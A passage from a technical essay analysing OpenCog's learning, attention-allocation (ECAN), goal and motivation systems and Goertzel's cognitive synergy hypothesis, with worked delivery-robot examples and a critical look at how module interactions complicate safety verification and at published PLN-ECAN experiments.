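What the programs will do, however, depends on the criterion. In the example of the three obstacle sensors, if the third has never fired alone, or the system has forgotten the one time it did, the table loses a row and `or($1 $2)` gets a perfect score. That program is also shorter than the correct one, so any preference for short programs will select it. MOSES's code has not changed and has no fault. Testing MOSES under a thousand criteria would not show what it will write under the next one, which in OpenCog may depend on truth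 values that PLN has just revised.

The rewrite for Hyperon could expose the search itself to such changes. iCog Labs' *MOSES-MORK*, a design for running MOSES inside a fast version of the AtomSpace, stores the candidate programs, the operations that vary them and the learned probabilities there. Unless the developers restrict access, another module could alter those probabilities during a search.

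One answer is to leave the learner unverified and check each program before it runs. This works well for the obstacle sensors. A checker tries all eight combinations, finds that `or($1 $2)` fails to stop when only the third sensor fires, and rejects the program regardless of how MOSES wrote it. The method requires someone to state exactly what the program must do, and the program has to be small or simple enough to check and stay the same afterwards. Looks and Goertzel's normal forms allow a program to call functions defined elsewhere, so if MOSES or another module later replaces one of those functions, the approved program will behave differently even though its own text is unchanged.

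## Attention and goals: how OpenCog decides what to think about and what to do

ECAN, OpenCog's attention system, largely determines whether PLN takes the neighbour's icy path into account. ECAN attaches two numbers to each Atom and keeps adjusting them.

### Two currencies

Short-term importance (STI) measures how urgently an Atom needs processing time, and long-term importance (LTI) measures how valuable it is to keep the Atom in memory. A street map might have high LTI all year but high STI only while the robot plans a route.

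*Economic Attention Networks* (Iklé, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) treats the two as separate currencies, with a central bank that holds whatever the Atoms don't. When an Atom is useful to PLN, MOSES or another module, the module sends it a stimulus, and the bank pays the Atom wages in both currencies. The bank also collects rent. *Economic Attention Allocation*, ferrouswheel's specification for the OpenCog code, also applies the scheme to the modules, which earn wages for work that helps achieve goals and pay rent for the resources they use.

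The Atoms with the highest STI form the attentional focus, which serves as OpenCog's working memory. Developers can set a module to take Atoms from the focus for some purposes and from the rest of the AtomSpace for others. Goertzel and colleagues say that ECAN also needs tuning to avoid "obsessive-compulsiveness or scatter-brainedness", which presumably means a focus that hardly changes or one that never settles.

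Importance also passes directly between Atoms along Hebbian links. A Hebbian link from one Atom to another holds the probability that the second is in the focus when the first is. According to iCog Labs' *metta-attention*, a project to rewrite ECAN in MeTTa, the idea is that currency flows from B to A if using A tends to lead to using B.

### Rent, wages and spreading

In each cycle, an Atom's STI, written s, changes as follows:

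`new s = s − rent + wages`

LTI follows equations of the same form. The rent on a positive STI is

`rent = Rent × max(0, log(20 × s / recentMaxSTI) / 2)`

where `Rent` is a setting and `recentMaxSTI` is the highest recent STI. Atoms with no more than a twentieth of that maximum pay nothing. With natural logarithms, a recent maximum of 100 and `Rent` at 10, an Atom with an STI of 100 pays 15.0, one with 60 pays 12.4 and one with 20 pays 6.9. More important Atoms pay more, but the rent takes only 15% of the first Atom's STI and 35% of the third's.

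The 2009 paper tests ECAN as a memory that must recall a stored pattern from a cue. Its wage formula therefore separates the m Atoms in the cue from the rest of the n Atoms:

`wages = Wage × Stimulus / m` for each Atom in the cue

`wages = Wage × Stimulus / (n − m)` for each of the others

The Atoms in the cue and the Atoms outside it receive the same total, so an Atom in the cue gains more than one outside it only if the cue contains fewer than half of all the Atoms. Iklé and colleagues expect this in OpenCog because a typical memory should occupy a small part of the network.

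The new STI values then change the Hebbian links. For two Atoms with positive STI, the weight c of the link between them becomes

`new c = ConjDecay × conj + (1 − conj) × c`

where `ConjDecay` is a setting and `conj` is the product of the two STI values after ECAN has divided each by the recent maximum. With `ConjDecay` at 0.5, Atoms with STI values of 100 and 60 raise a link of 0.3 to 0.42.

Finally, the Atoms spread their STI. ECAN rescales the values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and multiplies them by a matrix of shares:

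`v_i = (s_i − minSTI) / (maxSTI − minSTI)`

`new v = D × v`

The entry `d_ij` in the matrix D is the share of Atom j's amount that goes to Atom i. These shares come from the link weights, but no Atom can send more than a fraction `MaxSpread` of its amount. If its links add up to more, ECAN shrinks them in proportion. The Atom keeps the rest, and ECAN converts the results back to the original scale. In the simplest version, only Atoms in the focus spread their STI. In another, each Atom spreads with a probability of

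`(tanh(shape × (s_i − FocusBoundary)) + 1) / 2`

so an Atom exactly on the boundary of the focus spreads half the time. The setting `shape` controls how sharply the probability rises there.

### One round with three Atoms

Suppose the robot is again deciding whether to leave the parcel with the neighbour. The Atoms `leave-parcel`, `neighbour` and `icy-path` have STI values of 100, 60 and 20. The link between `leave-parcel` and `neighbour` has a weight of 0.3, the one between `neighbour` and `icy-path` 0.2, and the one between `leave-parcel` and `icy-path` 0.1. `MaxSpread` is 0.4, and an Atom needs an STI of 50 to be in the focus.

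Measured from the lowest STI, `leave-parcel` has an amount of 80. Its links add up to 0.4, so it sends 24 to `neighbour` and 8 to `icy-path`. `neighbour` has an amount of 40. Its links add up to 0.5, so ECAN shrinks them to 0.24 and 0.16, and `neighbour` sends 9.6 to `leave-parcel` and 6.4 to `icy-path`. `icy-path` sends nothing because it is outside the focus.

| Atom | STI before | Sends | Receives | STI after |
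|---|---|---|---|---|
| `leave-parcel` | 100 | 32 | 9.6 | 77.6 |
| `neighbour` | 60 | 16 | 24 | 68 |
| `icy-path` | 20 | 0 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

The total is still 180. `icy-path` has gained the most but remains outside the focus. If the links stay fixed and there is no rent or wages, it rises to 44.1 in the next round and 50.3 in the one after. If its link to `leave-parcel` had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.1, it would need five rounds to enter the focus.

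Suppose PLN takes its premises only from the focus and the robot decides after the third round. The robot considers the ice with the stronger link but ignores it with the weaker one. In both cases, its memory holds the same statement about the ice, with the same truth value.

### Proofs about ECAN alone

A developer can prove some properties of ECAN without looking at any other module. Spreading leaves the total STI unchanged, and rent and wages only move currency between the Atoms and the bank, so the combined total stays the same unless ECAN's controller adds or withdraws currency. The Atoms therefore can't all keep becoming more urgent at once.

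Conserving the currency does not ensure that the right Atoms hold it. According to *Patterns of Cognition* (2021), dynamic programming, a method for finding the best sequence of choices, could work out the best allocation but would be "insanely expensive". The paper calls ECAN's spreading a "crude but cheap approximation" of that allocation.

Iklé and colleagues also offer a theorem that ECAN converges to a fixed point for a limited range of settings. Their proof covers much less than a working ECAN. It follows a single STI value, holds wages constant and treats the probability that an Atom spreads as if it were the Atom's next STI. It also leaves out the Hebbian links, through which Atoms affect one another.

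A second version of ECAN adds welfare payments and extra taxes. With suitable settings, every Atom's income should eventually match its outgoings, though the paper only outlines the proof. But an Atom can break even at an STI of 20 or 100, so this stability doesn't determine whether `icy-path` is in the focus. Iklé and colleagues also note that convergence is sometimes undesirable, and developers can switch it off.

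ECAN's performance depends heavily on its settings. In preliminary experiments, its capacity was generally comparable to that of a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that recalls whole patterns from partial ones. This was true only when the settings let each pattern fit inside the focus.

Prediction is even harder within OpenCog, because wages depend on what the other modules do, which in turn depends on STI. Iklé and colleagues propose that PLN choose inference steps with probabilities proportional to the STI of the Atoms involved. PLN then rewards those Atoms according to how much the step increased the confidence of the knowledge in memory. ECAN updates the STI values, and PLN chooses again. A small early lead in STI can grow, since PLN is more likely to use Atoms with high STI, and using them can raise their STI further.

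New links also change where STI can spread. According to *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, ECAN alone has only a limited ability to predict which Atoms will matter next, and it does better once other modules have added links. A proof about ECAN must therefore make assumptions about the stimuli and links that the other modules supply. In *CogPrime Overview*, Goertzel (2012) acknowledges that mathematics cannot yet be used to analyse how systems this complex behave in the real world.

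### How a goal leads to an action

Goals are Atoms too. Programmers can supply the top-level ones, and Goertzel's examples for a robot in a preschool include pleasing the teacher, learning new skills and protecting its own body. ECAN and the concept formation modules, which invent new concepts, can also create top-level goals. Goertzel and colleagues think combining the two approaches is probably appropriate. A developer who has checked a fixed list of goals would then have to check each new one as it appears.

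PLN refines goals into subgoals. Goertzel's example is a virtual dog that wants food and notices that other dogs are often heading towards food, so it adopts the subgoal of following them. If the other dogs are going to a pond, the virtual dog can achieve its subgoal without finding food.

To choose an action, CogPrime uses rules of the form

`Context AND Procedure → Goal`

Goertzel calls such a rule a cognitive schematic. It means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, the system can expect to achieve the goal. The rule's truth value expresses how certain this is. The formula that MOSES uses to score procedures covers the link from procedure to goal, and the schematic adds the context in which that link holds.

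Different modules fill in different parts of the rule. Suppose the virtual dog's goal is to please its owner, and the context is that the owner says "fetch" and a stick is nearby. MOSES then looks for a procedure to achieve that goal. If the dog already knows that begging has brought it food, PLN looks for a context in which begging should work again, probably one with a friendly person in it. Concept formation supplies new categories for describing contexts. For example, after meeting several mean dogs, the virtual dog may form a concept of "pit bull".

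PLN also estimates the truth value of the complete rule. To predict whether asking Bob for food will work, it can use records of earlier requests to Bob or reason from his response to requests for toys. The system can also run simulations and count how often the procedure succeeds.

This division of labour lets one module change the meaning of a rule that another has checked. Suppose the delivery robot has a reliable rule for handing over parcels when the path is clear. If concept formation later widens "clear path" to include wet paths, the rule applies in conditions that nobody tested, even though neither the procedure nor the rule's wording has changed.

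### Drives and moods in OpenPsi

OpenPsi adds drives and moods to the choice of action. *OpenPsi* (Cai, Goertzel and colleagues, 2013) formalised part of psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory and applied it to video games. According to *PSI* (2013), the theory is built around five basic human needs, which people satisfy through perception, memory and planning. In such models, emotions correspond to settings called modulators, which influence how the system perceives, remembers and acts. For instance, a robot with a low battery might become less likely to switch tasks.

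*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) adapts the approach to conversation. OpenPsi adjusts the modulators before the system selects an action, and the newer MetaMo framework makes motivation change smoothly and stay within bounds. Feelings are names for typical combinations of needs and modulators, so a person can read them as a summary of the system's state.

A developer could check the bounds on the modulators separately. But if two actions are almost equally attractive, a small change within those bounds can alter which one the system picks.

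### Which considerations count

Goertzel claims that an AGI with a sensible ethical goal system and rigorous uncertain inference should reliably behave far more ethically than any human. For that to hold, the AGI must also attend to the relevant facts.

Suppose PLN chooses one of the three Atoms at each inference step, with a probability proportional to its STI after the round of spreading above. `icy-path` then has a 19% chance of being chosen at each step. If the STI values stay the same, PLN has a 35% chance of missing it in all of the first five steps and a 1.4% chance of missing it in all of the first twenty. A 1.4% chance may be low enough for ordinary planning, but a safety property must hold in every case.

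Goals compete for attention in the same way. CogPrime divides attention among them using STI and a variant of ECAN based on requests for service. Because STI is limited, an urgent delivery can draw attention away from the goal of avoiding harm, even if nobody has changed that goal.

A developer could instead make the robot search the whole AtomSpace for ice before every delivery, whatever the STI values are. The search would find the record of the icy path as long as the system had not forgotten it.

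### What the system forgets

LTI determines which Atoms stay in memory. In each cycle, the 2009 version forgets a fixed percentage of the links, starting with those with the lowest LTI, so it forgets some links even if all of them are useful.

New experiences are especially likely to be lost. According to *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), links that record recent experience have high STI but low LTI by default. If the robot nearly has an accident in the morning, the record gets attention straight away but may be among the first to disappear unless its LTI rises.

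Goertzel describes the aim of forgetting as keeping the smallest set of Atoms from which the system can regenerate a larger useful set with modest computation. Conclusions are suited to forgetting because PLN can derive them again if their premises survive. Forgetting observations is riskier, because PLN can't derive from general knowledge that a particular path is icy. Rare exceptions are also hard to regenerate from a rule that summarises the usual cases.

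Forgetting can also distort the remaining evidence. Suppose the system forgets four of the robot's five records of harmful routine actions because no module has used them for a long time. If PLN then recalculates from the surviving records, the share of routine actions that were harmless rises from 90% to 98%, and the estimated probability that leaving the parcel is harmless rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A robot that required a probability of at least 0.8 would now leave the parcel, and a search of the AtomSpace would not find the four missing records.

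## Cognitive synergy: the hypothesis and its formal model

OpenCog's designers made PLN, MOSES and ECAN depend on one another to achieve cognitive synergy. Goertzel proposed synergy as a general hypothesis about intelligence in 2009 and gave it a mathematical form in 2017.

### The 2009 hypothesis

Goertzel (2009), in *Cognitive synergy*, asks whether every system must obey certain principles to reach advanced general intelligence with a feasible amount of computing. He proposes that the system must have different methods of creating knowledge for different kinds of memory, and that these methods must help one another overcome the combinatorial explosions that each kind of memory brings.

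Goertzel names five kinds of memory. The table gives an example of each for the delivery robot, along with the method *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) proposes for that kind of memory.

| Memory | Example | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | The neighbour's path is icy | PLN |
| Procedural | How to ring a doorbell | MOSES |
| Sensory and episodic | This morning's near accident | Simulation for events, a layered neural network for perception |
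| Attentional | Ice deserves attention tonight | ECAN |
| Intentional | Deliver the parcel | PLN and ECAN together |

The division is based on a view of the system's environment. Goertzel (2009), in *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, starts from a community of embodied, communicating agents and counts something as simple if they can easily communicate it. With some further assumptions about the statistics of what they communicate, he arrives at separate but interacting systems for the five kinds of knowledge. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* adds that different types of knowledge tend to need different learning algorithms.

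This argument covers fewer systems than the word "must" suggests. According to the same 2021 paper, methods such as evolutionary program learning are probably of very limited interest when averaged over all computable goals and environments, because in many of them they only waste time, so their value depends on an environment like ours. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, likewise expect an intelligence's specific structures to reflect the tasks and environments in which it arose. The hypothesis is therefore best read as a claim about machines meant for environments roughly like the human one.

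Help from another module could make PLN's search much smaller. If PLN has ten choices at each step, there are ten billion possible chains of ten steps. If another module supplies the right conclusion for the halfway point, PLN only has to find two chains of five steps, one to the halfway point and one from it. That leaves about 200,000 possible chains, a search 50,000 times smaller. A wrong halfway point doesn't reduce the search, and PLN may do a lot of work before this becomes clear.

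Goertzel's 2012 overview adds that each module must be able to take account of the details of the others' internal representations, and that the exchange must not slow the whole system down unreasonably. The modules therefore share half-finished work as well as final answers. For example, MOSES should be able to pick up a chain of reasoning where PLN got stuck. This connection is much closer than the usual one between software components, in which one sends a request and gets back a result.

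### Weak and strong forms

The weak form of the hypothesis, which few engineers would dispute, is only that cooperation between modules is useful. The strong form is that general intelligence on feasible hardware requires such cooperation.

The designers have used both kinds of wording. The 2009 paper uses "must", and *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) says that human-level AGI "intrinsically depends" on the interaction of several components. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues) says only that synergy "may serve as a foundation" for advanced AGI. The 2012 overview calls synergy important and presents CogPrime as one path among several.

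In an essay published by IIIM, an Icelandic research institute, Goertzel also conjectures that synergy between the right components, in a suitable architecture and environment, can be enough to yield "robust childlike intelligence". Someone could accept this and still reject the strong form, because other designs might also produce such intelligence.

Goertzel and Wigmore illustrate the strong form with an imaginary AGI that has ten critical components. With all ten it reaches human level, with eight it is dramatically impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They do not believe in any exact list of ten, and they expect quite different sets of components could work. But they think most workable sets would show the same steep drop in ability when a few components are missing.

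They also propose "tricky cognitive synergy", the hypothesis that for any given task, some simple specialised program will do better than an AGI that is missing several components. Parts that must cooperate with many others are more complicated and harder to build than parts that work alone, which they say matches their experience with OpenCog. If they are right, an unfinished AGI will do worse than specialised programs on every test, and developers should not worry much about a lack of impressive intermediate results.

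This makes the strong form very hard to test. One would expect a half-built system to perform weakly whether the hypothesis is right or the design is bad. Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledge that they have proved nothing. Goertzel's later plan to add one mechanism at a time and measure the result relies on the milder view that each worthwhile mechanism improves at least some scores.

In a comment under the 2011 post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued that the same sensitivity exists inside modules, so a small improvement in behaviour might require a large change in the mechanism, one that developers might never find. Goertzel agreed that most of OpenCog's modules have some of this sensitivity but thought careful design and tuning could deal with it.

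Progress in other kinds of AI has also made the strong form harder to maintain. In their 2023 paper on Hyperon, Goertzel and colleagues expected human-level AGI to be out of reach for "simplistic cognitive architectures", including any centred on large language models. Systems centred on such models have advanced a long way since then. The strong form could still be true if those systems fall short of general intelligence in some important respect, or if separate, cooperating processes have formed inside the networks. But the second possibility would make it harder still to say what evidence could refute the strong form.

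Developers could make the system easier to check for safety by restricting the exchange between modules. They would lose some efficiency if only the weak form holds, but if the strong form holds, the system might no longer achieve the general intelligence they set out to build.

### A module as a graph of state changes

*Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* tries to make the idea measurable. It describes the system as moving between states. A state is a statement that some pattern is present in the system, such as "the AtomSpace holds a record that the neighbour's path is icy". A link between two states gives the probability that the system moves from one to the other and can also record the cause.

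Each module then has its own graph of the state changes it causes and the states they connect. PLN's graph might contain a link from "the AtomSpace holds both premises about routine actions" to "the AtomSpace holds the conclusion about leaving the parcel". Since the graph describes a module only by its effects on the system, the model covers external programs as well as modules stored in the AtomSpace.

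Goertzel conjectures that most operations of a human-like mind, apart from changes to numerical weights, either merge two nodes in memory into one that inherits the links of both, or split one node into two that divide its links between them. For example, concept formation might merge `wet-path` and `icy-path` into `slippery-path`. If PLN, MOSES and the other processes all work mainly by merging and splitting, it should be easier to translate the work of one into the terms of another.

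In the model, every module also has a controller that chooses its next step. The controller searches the system's remembered history for patterns and estimates how likely each possible step is to lead to states that fulfil the system's goals better. The model describes an idealised OpenCog, because in 2017 the actual modules did not yet follow this method systematically. Goertzel planned to convert them over the next year or so.

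### Stuckness

A module is stuck when its controller finds no likely and well-supported step towards a state that fulfils the goals significantly better. The paper measures this on a scale from 0 to 1:

`conf = the largest value of g × c1 × e × c2 over all patterns P`

`stuck = 1 − conf`

P is a pattern that the module might bring about. The factor g is the average degree to which the system achieves its goals in near futures where P is present, with more weight on the more likely futures. The factor e is the controller's estimate of how likely the module is to bring P about, given certain resources. The factors c1 and c2 are the confidence in g and e, respectively.

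Suppose the robot finds the customer's gate locked, and PLN's controller considers two patterns. Handing the parcel over in person would serve the goals very well, but PLN has little information about how to achieve it. Leaving the parcel with the neighbour is a worse result that PLN can plan for.

| Pattern | g | c1 | e | c2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over in person | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
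| Leave with neighbour | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The larger product is 0.45, so PLN's stuckness is 0.55. In the model, the best action for a stuck module may be to transfer some of its processing time or memory to another module.

The formula is so strict that a module with 0.9 for all four factors has a stuckness of 0.34, although most people would say it knew what to do. The formula also differs from the verbal definition, which requires a significant improvement on the present state. It includes no comparison with the present, so if the robot's goals are already well satisfied and likely to stay so, a module can count as not stuck even when it has nothing to contribute.

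For safety, it matters more that stuckness depends on the module's own estimates, so a module that is confidently wrong does not trigger this kind of help. If PLN overlooks the icy path and confidently concludes that leaving the parcel is harmless, its stuckness is low, and nothing in the definition would prompt another module to step in.

### The synergy index

According to the paper, two modules have cognitive synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose PLN and MOSES each work on the same ten problems, and anything above 0.5 counts as stuck:

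| Situations | PLN | MOSES | Exactly one stuck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | not stuck | not stuck | no |
| 3 | stuck | not stuck | yes |
| 2 | not stuck | stuck | yes |
| 2 | stuck | stuck | no |

Exactly one module is stuck in five of the ten situations, which gives a score of 0.5.

The paper's index allows for degrees of stuckness. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals and takes a weighted average:

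`index = sum of (w_I × Prob_I) / sum of w_I`

`Prob_I` is the probability that exactly one of the two modules has a stuckness in interval I, and `w_I` is the weight the user gives that interval. The paper calculates these probabilities with a special method for graphs, but the share of situations is enough here. With two intervals that meet at 0.5, whenever only one module is in the upper interval, only the other is in the lower one, so the two probabilities are equal. Both are 0.5 here, which makes the index 0.5 whatever the weights.

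Taken literally, the definition produces odd results with smaller intervals. With ten equal intervals, a situation where PLN has a stuckness of 0.85 and MOSES 0.95 counts towards synergy twice, once for each interval, although both modules are almost completely stuck. If all ten intervals have the same weight, the highest possible score falls from 1 to 0.2, because the two modules can be in only two of the ten at a time. Scores from different divisions of the scale are therefore not comparable.

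Goertzel extends the index to three or more modules by counting situations where all but one are stuck. Eight modules have 28 pairs and 247 groups of two or more, so a full description of their synergy would need 247 scores.

A deeper problem is that the index counts complementary failures even if neither module helps the other. In the example, PLN is stuck 50% of the time and MOSES 40%. If two unconnected modules got stuck at those rates, independently of each other, exactly one would be stuck in `0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5` of all situations, so the example's score of 0.5 is no higher than chance.

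A useless module can get the top score. If it is always stuck and its partner never is, exactly one of the two is stuck every time. Successful cooperation can also lower the score, because once MOSES has solved PLN's problem, neither module is stuck.

The index is more useful as a measure of how often one module could help another. To find out whether help occurs, a developer would have to run the same ten problems with the exchange on and then off. The two where both modules are stuck would be especially informative. If the system solves those only when the modules can exchange work, the modules are doing something together that neither could do alone.

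### The cost of a detour

The paper's other measure comes closer to the idea of one process helping another, because it compares the resources needed for two routes to the same conclusion. In Goertzel's example, the task is to get from the conclusion that Bob is nice to the conclusion that Bob is helpful. PLN could do this by itself, or it could translate its information into a form that MOSES can use, let MOSES find the answer, and translate the answer back.

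The toy costs here are 100 units for PLN alone, 20 for MOSES to solve the problem, and 5 for each translation. The detour costs 5 + 20 + 5 = 30 units and saves 70. In general, synergy between a module A and a module B means that often

`cost(A to B) + cost(solve in B) + cost(B to A) ≪ cost(solve in A)`

where the sign `≪` means "is much less than". Translation has to be cheap for this to hold. At 40 units each way, the detour would cost 100 and save nothing.

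Goertzel states the inequality in category theory, a branch of mathematics about mappings that preserve structure. X and Y are stretches of thinking, and f is the step from one to the other. F_A(X) is the closest equivalent of X in which module A does all the work. This can be very expensive, for instance if X involves vision and A has to do it all by logic. A translation η from A's version to B's must satisfy

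`η_Y ∘ F_A(f) = F_B(f) ∘ η_X`

where the operation on the right of each `∘` comes first. For Bob, the equation means that PLN could draw its conclusion and then translate it, or translate its premise and let MOSES draw the conclusion, and the result would be the same.

Real modules may not meet this condition. PLN stores "Bob is nice" with a strength and a confidence, but a program that MOSES evolves may treat niceness as either true or false. The translation then discards both numbers, and someone has to decide how much confidence the returned conclusion deserves. The inequality compares only the resources used, so it cannot detect when a detour uses fewer resources because it has lost important information.

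It also leaves out failed attempts. Suppose MOSES solves such problems half the time, and PLN has to do the work itself whenever MOSES fails. The average then rises from 30 to 77.5 units. The detour saves effort on average here only if MOSES succeeds more than about 26% of the time. A real controller would have to estimate that rate in advance, and it might not choose the more efficient route even when one exists.

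### Conjectures about the model

Goertzel conjectures, but does not prove, that in agents with feasible resources, modules with a high index also satisfy the inequality. He hedges the claim with "likely" and "often". Two modules that fail in different situations but cannot exchange their work would be an exception, so the conjecture can hold only as a tendency.

A related conjecture is that the modules should be similar, but not too similar. Modules with almost identical graphs of state changes will succeed and fail in the same situations, while modules whose graphs have nothing in common can't use each other's partial results. Goertzel therefore expects the best pairs to have many translations that take little computation and keep the main structure but lose some detail, and far fewer that keep everything.

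For PLN and MOSES, he bases the translation on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches proofs in logic with programs. He describes it as an exact match between the state changes of logical inference and those of program execution. This supports the claim that translation is possible, but doesn't show how many resources it takes. It is also hard to reconcile with his preference for inexact translations, unless exact ones usually take too many resources to be practical. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* adds that another paper from 2017 gives explicit mappings between the grammar of language, the structure of actions and perceptions, and logical inferences. Those mappings connect forms of knowledge, but it takes a further argument to show that they let learning algorithms cooperate.

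Goertzel applies the model to PrimeAGI, where the pattern miner, PLN and MOSES all take a pattern and try to extend it. The pattern miner uses brute force, PLN uses probabilistic logic and MOSES uses evolution, so any of them might succeed where the others are stuck. Similarly, new concepts can be formed by clustering existing ones or by blending them, and each method could supply the other with material. He thinks their synergy is clear in principle but says nobody had studied it systematically. He calls these arguments "hand-wavy" and describes the paper as an early step toward a proper analysis.

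He also extends the model to working memory and long-term memory, to a system's models of itself and of others, and to the different "subselves" of one person. When someone puts a problem aside and the answer comes to mind later, he suggests, unconscious processing took fewer resources than direct thought would have. This breadth is attractive, but it weakens the model somewhat, because almost any two processes with different strengths fit it. Only measuring the resources used could separate the pairs that really help each other from the rest.

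Goertzel's later paper, *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, describes conditions in which simple approximate algorithms should come close to the best possible decisions. The straightforward version of this result assumes that the memory stays unchanged while an algorithm works through it, so it no longer holds if other processes add their conclusions in the meantime. Goertzel calls this a serious limitation, though he thinks such changes often make no significant difference. In a system designed for synergy, modules routinely change the memory while others are using it.

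### Which modules help which

Long before the formal model, the designers listed specific ways they expected modules to help each other. Goertzel and colleagues' Hyperon paper reprints four tables of these from the book *Engineering General Intelligence*. The tables cover eight functions: uncertain inference (PLN), procedure learning (mainly MOSES), attention allocation (ECAN), concept formation, map formation, the goal system, simulation, and the recognition of patterns in perception and movement. Map formation turns a group of Atoms that are often active together into a single new Atom.

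In shortened form, these are the entries for the first four functions:

| Receives help | From PLN | From MOSES | From ECAN | From concept formation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLN | – | Finds new patterns when a chain of inference is stuck | Prunes the search | Shortens chains of inference |
| MOSES | Applies experience from earlier problems | – | Guides choices during the search | Makes programs more compact |
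| ECAN | Infers new Hebbian links | Finds patterns in past activity | – | Supplies concepts that direct attention better |
| Concept formation | Judges the value of new concepts | Searches for good blends | Rates concepts by past attention | – |

Eight functions can help one another in 56 ways, counting each direction separately. The tables describe a specific form of help for 46 of these and list "No significant direct synergy" for the other ten. Of the 28 pairs, 20 help each other in both directions and six in only one. PLN and ECAN each help all seven of the other functions. The remaining two pairs, simulation with map formation and simulation with the goal system, have no direct help in either direction. They are still connected indirectly, because simulation supplies data to ECAN, which helps both map formation and the goal system.

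These numbers reflect the designers' expectations. Many entries say what one function "can" or "may" do for another, and the Hyperon paper says only that the synergies are "suspected to be critical" for advanced AGI on the CogPrime approach. The count also depends on how one divides the mind into functions, because several functions can share the same software. PLN, for example, does much of the goal refinement.

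The entries also describe very different kinds of help. Map formation could hardly work without the raw data that ECAN provides. Simulation gives PLN a useful way to test speculative conclusions, but PLN can reason without it. Only one of the 46 entries, the help that MOSES gives PLN, mentions a module getting stuck. Most of the others describe a regular supply of concepts, data or guidance, so the tables cover far more than the formal definition of synergy does. For anyone trying to prove something about a single module, this regular supply matters as much as occasional help when the module is stuck, because the module's results depend on it all the time.

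Goertzel and colleagues describe synergy as modules working together rather than against each other, but the tables contain no entries for harm, and neither the index nor the inequality measures how much one module worsens another's results. One module can help or harm another through the same routes. For example, a widened concept of "clear path" may give PLN a shorter chain of inference that leads to a wrong conclusion.

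## Experiments on cognitive synergy

OpenCog's developers have tested only a few of the ways they expect modules to help one another. Their published experiments mostly pair PLN with one other module, either ECAN, MOSES or the pattern miner.

### PLN and ECAN on two standard problems

Harrigan, Goertzel and colleagues (2014), in *Guiding Probabilistic Logical Inference with Nonlinear Dynamical Attention Allocation*, ran PLN and ECAN together on two common test problems for Markov Logic Networks (MLNs), which calculate probabilities from weighted logical rules.

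The first, the "smokes" problem, involves a few people, their friendships and their smoking. The system has to estimate how likely each person is to have cancer. PLN's results were reasonably close to published results for an MLN:

| Person | PLN (strength) | MLN (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| Edward | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Anna | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bob | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Frank | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The two methods gave the same order, except that PLN ranked Bob and Frank equally. PLN also gave all four conclusions the maximum confidence of 1, although the MLN's figures differ from PLN's by up to 0.15.

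The second problem is to sort research papers into categories using their authors and citations. The full version has about 430,000 pieces of evidence, and a smaller one has 1,000. Human raters agree on 72% of papers, while simple statistical methods reach up to 66% accuracy and MLNs do about as well. Harrigan and colleagues say that PLN handles both problems adequately, but they give no accuracy score for PLN on the second.

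ECAN added little on either problem, and the team called the results "more educational than successful". The team suspected that the problems contained too little irrelevant information for an attention system to filter out, and predicted that ECAN would help if the smokes problem included many irrelevant facts or if the other problem included the words in each paper.

### The smokes problem with added noise

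Two years later the group tested the first prediction in *Controlling combinatorial explosion in inference via synergy with nonlinear-dynamical attention allocation* (Goertzel, Belachew and colleagues, 2016). They added random smokers to the smokes problem, each with five random associates. The links for these extra people had a strength of 0.2 for smoking and 0.85 for friendship. PLN still had to reach the right conclusions about Anna, Bob, Edward and Frank.

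This time PLN used forward chaining, with no particular question to answer. PLN and ECAN worked in a loop:

1. PLN picks a starting Atom by tournament, in which the Atom with the highest STI among a few candidates wins.
2. PLN draws a conclusion, such as "Bob smokes", and the system measures how surprising it is.
3. If the conclusion is surprising enough, its STI rises.
4. ECAN spreads STI to related Atoms, such as Bob's friends, so PLN is more likely to pick them next.

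"Bob smokes" counts as surprising if Bob is much more likely to smoke than the average person in memory. The score was

`surprise = JSD × 10^JSD`

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. A divergence of 0.1 scores 0.13 and one of 0.5 scores 1.58, so the formula greatly favours the most unusual conclusions. The team chose it because it worked, and left the search for a better justified formula to later research.

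Each cycle consisted of five inference steps and one round of ECAN, and the team averaged its results over 100 runs. As the noise increased, the number of cycles that PLN needed with ECAN stayed in roughly the same range, apart from some erratic variation. Without ECAN, PLN failed to reach the right conclusions once there was appreciable noise. Goertzel and colleagues describe the saving as "many fewer inference steps" but don't express it as a ratio, and they had no finishing time for PLN alone to compare with.

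This is the best experimental evidence for synergy in OpenCog, and to the team's credit, they had predicted the result. But they designed the noise to suit ECAN and changed ECAN during the experiments. The attentional focus sometimes became so large that it slowed PLN down, so they limited it to 30 Atoms. They also adjusted the rent in every cycle to match the wages, because the old rule made ECAN behave erratically. Both changes are sensible, but the new settings may not suit other problems.

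PLN without ECAN was also a weak baseline, because it had no good way to select what to reason about. A much simpler filter might have worked as well as ECAN. Backward chaining, which the team had used on the original problem, might have too, because a search that starts from the question of whether Anna has cancer is less likely to consider strangers.

The experiment also did not test whether the help had to be mutual. ECAN guided PLN's choices, and PLN's surprising conclusions guided ECAN, but the team did not run a version without PLN's signals to ECAN. Counting inference steps leaves out the computing time that ECAN uses.

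PLN had the same rules and facts in both versions, but it needed ECAN to reach the right conclusions in a reasonable time. Disconnecting the two would have made them easier to check separately, but it would also have kept PLN from reaching those conclusions in time.

### Gene data and virtual agents

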